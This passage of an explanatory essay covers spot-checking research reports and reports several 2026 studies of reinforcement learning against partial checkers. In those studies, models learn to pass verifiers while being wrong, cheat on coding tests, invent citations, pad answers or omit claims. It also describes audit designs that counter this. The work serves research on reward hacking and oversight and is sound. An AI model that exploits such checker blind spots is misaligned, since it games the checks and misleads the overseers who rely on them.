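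The evidence from schools is less direct. Lazear cites a survey of 200 people which suggested that teachers typically had to spend eight to ten hours a week preparing for a Texas test. The researchers argued that this raised scores without changing what pupils knew. In a North Carolina survey of 236 people, two-thirds of teachers reported spending more time on reading and writing because of a test, and 56% reported spending more time on maths. Pupils reportedly spent over a fifth of their lessons practising for it. Both surveys rely on people's own accounts and have no comparison group, so they are better evidence that teachers respond to predictable tests than of what pupils lose.

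Lazear doesn't conclude that tests should always be unpredictable. Primary school teachers often tell young children which ten words will be in Friday's spelling test, because they might otherwise learn none. By the same logic, a city with a weak penalty and a small checking budget might get more from a consultancy by telling it which claims matter.

### Questioning the writer after delivery

Some methods still work when the writer knows almost everything about them. One is to ask the writer about details after the report is final. The writer may know that questions are coming, but can't prepare for all of them without doing most of the research.

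The questions have to lead to something the official can check, because a language model can produce plausible details for a false claim in seconds. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published in September 2026, counts an answer as evidence only if it passes a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim, which excludes answers to questions that merely ask for clarification. Its example is a conference schedule meant to have no clashes. If the schedule has to meet *J* requirements and the organiser checks one at random against fixed records, a faulty schedule fails the check with probability at least 1/*J*. The model can't lower that probability by answering cleverly, because the requirement is chosen at random.

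Suppose the bus report says that electric buses can complete all 40 of the city's routes in winter. The official can draw five routes at random, ask for the calculation behind each, and compare the distances and timetables with the city's own records. If ten routes are too long, the five checks have a 78% chance of including at least one of them. If only one route is too long, the chance is 12.5%. When one exception would overturn the decision, the official should check the longest route first.

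The official can also follow up on an answer that sounds suspicious, but the writer's answers could steer the conversation away from the weak points. The paper deals with this by requiring each round to use a check of known strength, such as a random requirement, with a probability fixed before the round begins. The overall chance of accepting a false claim then stays below a chosen limit, even if the writer adapts its answers to everything asked so far.

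Extra rounds also raise the chance of rejecting a true claim, since the writer may answer badly or the official may make a mistake. If both do their part correctly 97% of the time in each round, a true claim has an 86% chance of surviving five rounds but only a 54% chance of surviving 20.

There is little evidence yet on how well this works in practice. The paper's simulations used one model to question another on difficult exam questions. Answers that survived without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. However, the questioning model rejected most of the wrong answers that the other had been told to defend. The paper also reviews earlier experiments with human judges, in which many mistakes happened because the person defending an answer obscured the relevant evidence, so the official has good reason to consult records the writer doesn't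 control.

### Limiting the length of the report

Padding a report with easy, true claims makes a pass less informative and weakens deterrence. If the official always makes 10 random checks and the consultancy stretches the report from 80 claims to 160, each claim's chance of being checked falls from 1 in 8 to 1 in 16. For deterrence to work, the penalty then has to exceed 16 times the saving instead of 8 times.

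The official can prevent this by openly committing to check a fixed share of the claims instead of a fixed number. If the share is one in eight, a report of 160 claims gets 20 checks. If the official can't do that many, the contract can limit the report to 80 claims.

A limit on length may encourage the consultancy to pack several claims into one sentence, or to drop qualifications that the reader needs. The consultancy could also replace exact statements with vague ones that no evidence could disprove. To make this harder, the city can require a numbered list of claims with every report, each with its source and the conditions under which it holds. The official should check the list for missing or merged claims before making the draw, and send it back if it describes the battery's life as "long" instead of giving a figure.

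## What happens when a model is trained against spot-checks?

People at a consultancy may work out how the official chooses which claims to check. Training can fit a model to the same checking policy even if no one, including the model, has worked it out.

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a checker scores each one, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a developer trains a model to write reports like the one on buses, and scores each report only on its ten headline figures. The model writes 16 versions, and four of them get all ten figures right. Three of those four also contain guessed maintenance costs. The update makes all four more likely, including the guesses, because the score doesn't depend on the maintenance costs. Researching those costs could even lower the score if it used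 up searches that the headline figures needed.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

A model that is told the checking rule in its instructions can act on it at once, but the effect ends when the instructions change, and the official can ask to read them. A habit learned in training stays in the model, affects reports that nobody will check, and leaves no written rule to find.

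The official's ten checks change the model only if the developer uses the results in training. But selecting instructions can have a similar effect. If the consultancy tries 20 sets and keeps the one whose reports pass most often, it may end up with instructions that produce good headline figures and careless maintenance figures.

The effect of an instruction can also depend on a model's training. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked 12 versions of open models 900 questions, changing only the wording of the request. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of invented ones in versions that had been through post-training, which teaches a model to respond to requests, but not in versions from before that stage. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. A simple scoring program that looked only at surface features of the citations scored the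 post-trained versions' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations. Rewarding answers for looking well sourced could produce this pattern, but so could simply following a request for sources. Naboulsi concludes that identifying the cause would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

### When the check covers only part of the answer

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) tested this on a toy task in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. A small model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

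If *p* is the share of answers the checker accepts and *q* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then

share of answers that are correct = *p*(1 − *q*)

Training raises *p*, and the reward doesn't depend on *q*. In this experiment, *q* reached about 98%. Wrong answers that pass contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are, so they can become even more common. In simpler simulations, the outcome depended on the starting value of *q*. When it was 10%, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30%, correctness improved for a while and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

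Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer can't detect the problem without outside evidence, because the prompts, answers and scores in the training record would look the same if every accepted answer were right. When they audited every accepted answer and used the results to correct the training, 97.2% of answers to new prompts were correct. Auditing a random quarter gave 95.2%. A quarter was probably enough because most of the accepted errors were of one kind, so catching some of them taught the model to avoid the rest. A partial audit may work less well for research reports, which can contain many unrelated kinds of error.

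*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that is closer to citation checking. A model had to explain why a computer system had allowed or blocked a request by naming which of ten features had determined the decision. The researchers could calculate the right answer exactly. One of their checkers tested only whether the named features were enough to justify the decision, so it didn't penalize the model for naming irrelevant ones as well. In the two runs with this checker, the model went from naming five or six features to about eight. In the first run, the checker's score reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training against an exact checker raised the true score to about 0.87.

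A checker that tests only whether some cited source supports each claim has the same weakness, because a report could pass by citing every page the agent found. Random mistakes also did harm. When the checker misread 15% of the features, the true score ended between 0.65 and 0.68. But for a given amount of misranking, checkers that overrated answers did more damage than those that underrated them. The size of the damage varied a lot when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with other software and models, so only the direction is reliable.

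### Targeted and random audits

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing what to audit during training. A weak check runs on every response, but the model can pass it without solving the problem. A strong check is reliable, but the budget is only large enough to run it on some of the responses that pass the weak one. A response counts as cheating if it passes the weak check but would fail the strong one.

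The comparison used programming problems from LeetCode and arithmetic puzzles from Countdown-Code, which are answered in code. The models were small, with three to four billion parameters, and were already cheating in about a quarter of their responses when the comparison began. Training ran for another 40 steps. The budget was 33% of weak passes in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code.

The targeted method starts with the questions on which the fewest responses passed the weak check, and audits every pass on those questions until the budget runs out. Unlike choosing claims because they matter or look doubtful, this method relies on the way training compares each response with the others to the same question. In LeetCode, with 16 responses per question, a response that is the only one to pass scores 3.75 standard deviations above the group's average. If 12 of the 16 pass, each scores only 0.56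 above it. Cheating is therefore reinforced most strongly where passes are rare, so an audit there removes the most reinforcement.

The table gives the results for LeetCode, with the same penalty for every caught cheat.

| Responses audited | Cheating in the last ten steps |
| --- | --- |
| None | 53% |
| Single passes at random | 46% to 56% |
| All passes on random questions | 36% to 52% |
| All passes on the questions with fewest passes | Near zero |

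Each range covers three runs. Targeted audits also used about half as many strong checks as random audits, because the budget for strong checks was a share of the passes, and passes fell as cheating disappeared. In Countdown-Code, a single run with random questions ended with 50% cheating, compared with 0.08% for targeted audits.

### Why the penalty mattered as much as the selection

In LeetCode, a pass scores 3.5 and an ordinary failure scores 0.5. Suppose four of 16 responses pass by cheating and the other 12 fail. The average score is 1.25, so each cheating response scores 2.25 above average, and training makes cheating more likely. The next table shows what happens if the strong check catches all four cheating responses.

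| Score for a caught cheat | Cheats, relative to the average | Failures, relative to the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 (no audit) | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

Scoring a caught cheat as an ordinary failure makes all 16 scores in the group equal, so the model learns nothing from that group, while training still reinforces the cheats that nobody audited. Under this mild penalty, auditing questions with low pass rates left cheating at 46%, no better than auditing random questions (42%). Scoring a caught cheat −2.5 instead pushes the model away from cheating exactly as strongly as the cheat would have pushed it toward cheating if uncaught. With this score, auditing the same number of low-pass-rate questions cut cheating to 0.04%.

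The deterrence arithmetic from the previous section helps explain why random audits failed even with the harsher penalty. If audits cover a third of passes, cheating scores an average of 0.33 × (−2.5) + 0.67 × 3.5, or about 1.5, well above the 0.5 for failing honestly. At this penalty, random audits would have to cover more than half of all passes before cheating scored worse than honest failure. The average is only a guide, because the LeetCode training also rescales scores within each group.

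A developer can get round this by increasing the penalty to make up for the cheats that escape, using the same Horvitz-Thompson weighting that corrects an uneven sample. In Countdown-Code a pass scores 1.2, and the intended score for a cheat was −0.8. With a 28% chance of an audit, each caught cheat has to score −5.94, since

0.28 × (−5.94) + 0.72 × 1.2 ≈ −0.8

Random audits with this weighting brought cheating below 1% in all three runs. But the trained models' accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of models trained with targeted audits. Reweighting by whole questions lowered accuracy by a similar amount, 8 to 11.5 points. When Li and colleagues audited every pass, accuracy stayed within about two points of the targeted method. The loss therefore came from the randomness of the reweighted audits and how they were spread, though the researchers haven't identified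 which part of the randomness caused it. In LeetCode, reweighting by whole questions didn't detectably lower accuracy, but accuracy there barely changed even when cheating was widespread.

Targeting also fails when it covers too few passes. In LeetCode, it worked when it covered 20% of passes but failed at 10%, leaving cheating at 40% to 45%. A much heavier penalty at 10% reduced cheating only briefly.

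### Training the auditor as well

In the experiments so far, only the model was trained. Agarwal and colleagues also trained the checker. One model wrote a program or declined to answer, and a second model, the auditor, read the program and either accepted it or wrote a test meant to expose a bug. As in the inspection game, the auditor has less reason to check when the first model is more careful, so the researchers let the rewards change during training.

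They began by stating how much they valued each outcome.

| Outcome | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Correct program, no objection | 1 |
| Wrong program, bug caught | 0.5 |
| No answer | 0.1 |
| Correct program, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, bug missed | −1 |

A controller then tried eight sets of rewards for the two models and favoured those that led to better outcomes on separate problems. The researchers call any wrong program a hallucination. Over training, the share of hallucinated responses fell from 62% to 29%. The best comparison method, which kept its rewards fixed, ended at 60%. The headline 52% reduction is the difference between 60% and 29%, relative to 60%.

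On a different set of programming problems, the rate was 57%, compared with 84% for a model trained on a simple fixed reward. Much of that improvement came from the model declining to answer, and it solved fewer problems overall than the fixed-reward model. Each method had only one training run. The experiment used ready-made tests to determine which programs were correct, so it doesn't show that an AI auditor can replace reliable evidence.

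Updating a checker can also make it worse, as Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) explain in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*. Suppose a good report needs both correct numbers and sound conclusions, and a developer judges a number checker by how well its scores separate good reports from bad ones. Once the model gets nearly all its numbers right, most bad reports have correct numbers but unsound conclusions, so even a perfect number checker looks useless. In a test with maths problems, a perfect answer-format checker's measured performance fell from 0.92 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, because the model had learned the format.

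The developer might respond by retraining the checker on the model's latest reports, which contain hardly any wrong numbers to learn from. In an experiment with heart recordings, this kind of retraining made the checker worse at judging output from other sources. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend keeping examples of the old errors and testing the checker on them.

### Shorter, vaguer and padded answers

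When models are trained on long factual answers, which are somewhat like research reports, a program usually splits each answer into claims, searches for evidence on each, and calculates the share with support, called factual precision. An answer with a single claim, which is true, has a precision of 100%, while an answer with 49 true claims and one false one has 98%, so a model can raise its score by leaving out claims.

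This happens in practice. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with several rewards. The table shows the results for one of them, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama. Coverage measures how many points on each question's checklist the answer included.

| What the reward measured | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage score | Claims per answer |
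| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 21% | 0.36 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 51% | 0.16 | 8.6 |
| Coverage only | 15% | 0.53 | 34.5 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 38% | 0.46 | 17.8 |

Rewarding support alone more than doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers lost over half their claims and covered much less of what the question asked. The other model showed the same pattern, with claims falling from 16.0 to 11.7. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes models that avoided errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers. In the bus report, writing "electric buses lose some range in winter" would be safer than giving the 30% figure, but much less useful to the official.

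A model can also add true claims that nobody asked for. In an early experiment in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a model answered a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes with one sentence about him and a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The researchers then trained an eight-billion-parameter model with different rewards and measured the win rate, which is how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

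| What the reward measured | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 45% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Precision | 70% | 30.0 | 44% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 75% | 38.3 | 37% |
| Precision and relevance | 68% | 29.0 | 54% |

Training with the second reward produced the highest precision and the most supported claims, but also the answers that the judge rated lowest. Chen and colleagues found that general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both figures.

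*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for caution about such gains. The researchers retrained one small model with five published methods, including the one from Chen and colleagues, and found no substantial improvement over the original model. One method, built around short questions, got the highest precision on biographies by averaging only 0.6 claims per answer. With every method, about two-fifths of the long answers contained true but irrelevant claims.

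Some of this padding existed before training, since the untrained model's precision also fell by about seven points when the researchers stopped counting irrelevant claims. They trained their version of Chen and colleagues' method for only a tenth of the original steps, so their result doesn't refute the original one.

### Rewards that discourage padding and omission

One remedy, shown in the last row of each table, is to reward relevance or coverage along with accuracy. How well this works depends on the weights. When Chen and colleagues kept the relevance reward but put ten times as much weight on the number of supported claims, the win rate dropped from 52% to 46%.

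*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) charges a fixed cost, ε, for every claim. A true claim earns 1 − ε and a false one loses ε. Adding a claim that has a probability *t* of being true therefore changes the expected score by

*t*(1 − ε) − (1 − *t*)ε = *t* − ε

With ε at 0.3, the model gains on average from any claim that is more than 30% likely to be true. This discourages wild guesses, but the model still gains the most from the easiest facts, so a paragraph on the history of the city's buses would score very well.

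Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, deal with easy facts by using a reward that requires each part of an answer to be both correct and necessary. Rewarding coverage alone had produced long answers with unnecessary or false content, and these answers beat the original model's only 10.6% of the time on a set of medical questions. With the new reward, that rose to 68.0%.

A research agent can give a good final answer without using its sources. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that earned high rewards for correct formatting and correct answers even though their searches had no influence on their reasoning. Its method makes the agent name the evidence it finds useful at each step, then alters that evidence and rewards the agent if its judgement of the evidence changes accordingly. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) scores agents on whether cited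 evidence supports the steps of their reasoning, and adds that score only when the final answer is correct. Both methods make unsupported guessing harder, but they depend on a checker that can detect when evidence matters.

### What carries over to research reports

None of these experiments trained a model on long research reports while checking only some of the claims. The general mechanism very probably applies there too, because it needs only a reward that misses some errors, and the work on long answers shows models adapting to such rewards in ordinary prose. The percentages are much less likely to apply, because most come from small models and short training runs, often on tasks where errors were easy to produce and one trick worked repeatedly.

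The advantage of targeted audits is the hardest result to transfer to long reports. It depends on having many responses to the same question, a weak check that clearly separates passes from failures, and a strong check that is quick and reliable. One of the Countdown-Code runs used 1,498 strong checks. At twenty hours for a full check of an 80-claim report, that many checks would take about 30,000 hours. Automated checking is far quicker. Chen and colleagues cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds by running the checker on 32 specialised processors.

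Automated checkers make mistakes, which affect a model repeatedly during training. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims that a widely used checker had already judged. Where both people agreed, the checker had correctly judged 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained on those verdicts would often lose reward for well-supported claims. Heavy penalties for failed checks would make this worse and could push the model towards claims that are easy to confirm. Human checking wouldn't remove the problem, because the two people agreed on only 78% of claims.

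A checker's consistent mistakes are more dangerous than its occasional ones. Suppose a checker catches every invented source but never notices when a real figure describes the wrong kind of bus. Training would then remove the invented sources but leave the misapplied figures, and the model's reports would pass more often. Li and colleagues warn that their strong check carries the same risk if it has blind spots.

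Random selection still has an advantage when the same model writes many reports. Training might compare two versions of the bus report, one with a single false claim and one with seven, by checking ten random claims in each. If the checks are perfect, the more accurate version scores higher 57% of the time, the two tie 38% of the time, and the less accurate version scores higher 5% of the time. A single comparison can mislead, but thousands of them together reward accuracy in every part of the report. If training checked a fixed list of ten headline figures instead, and the errors were elsewhere, the two versions would always tie.

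Choosing claims at random won't reveal errors that the check can't detect. A developer can look for such blind spots before training by giving the checker examples with known faults, including padding and misapplied figures. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their checkers this way and also did a short trial run. Together, the results mostly predicted which kind of failure training would produce.
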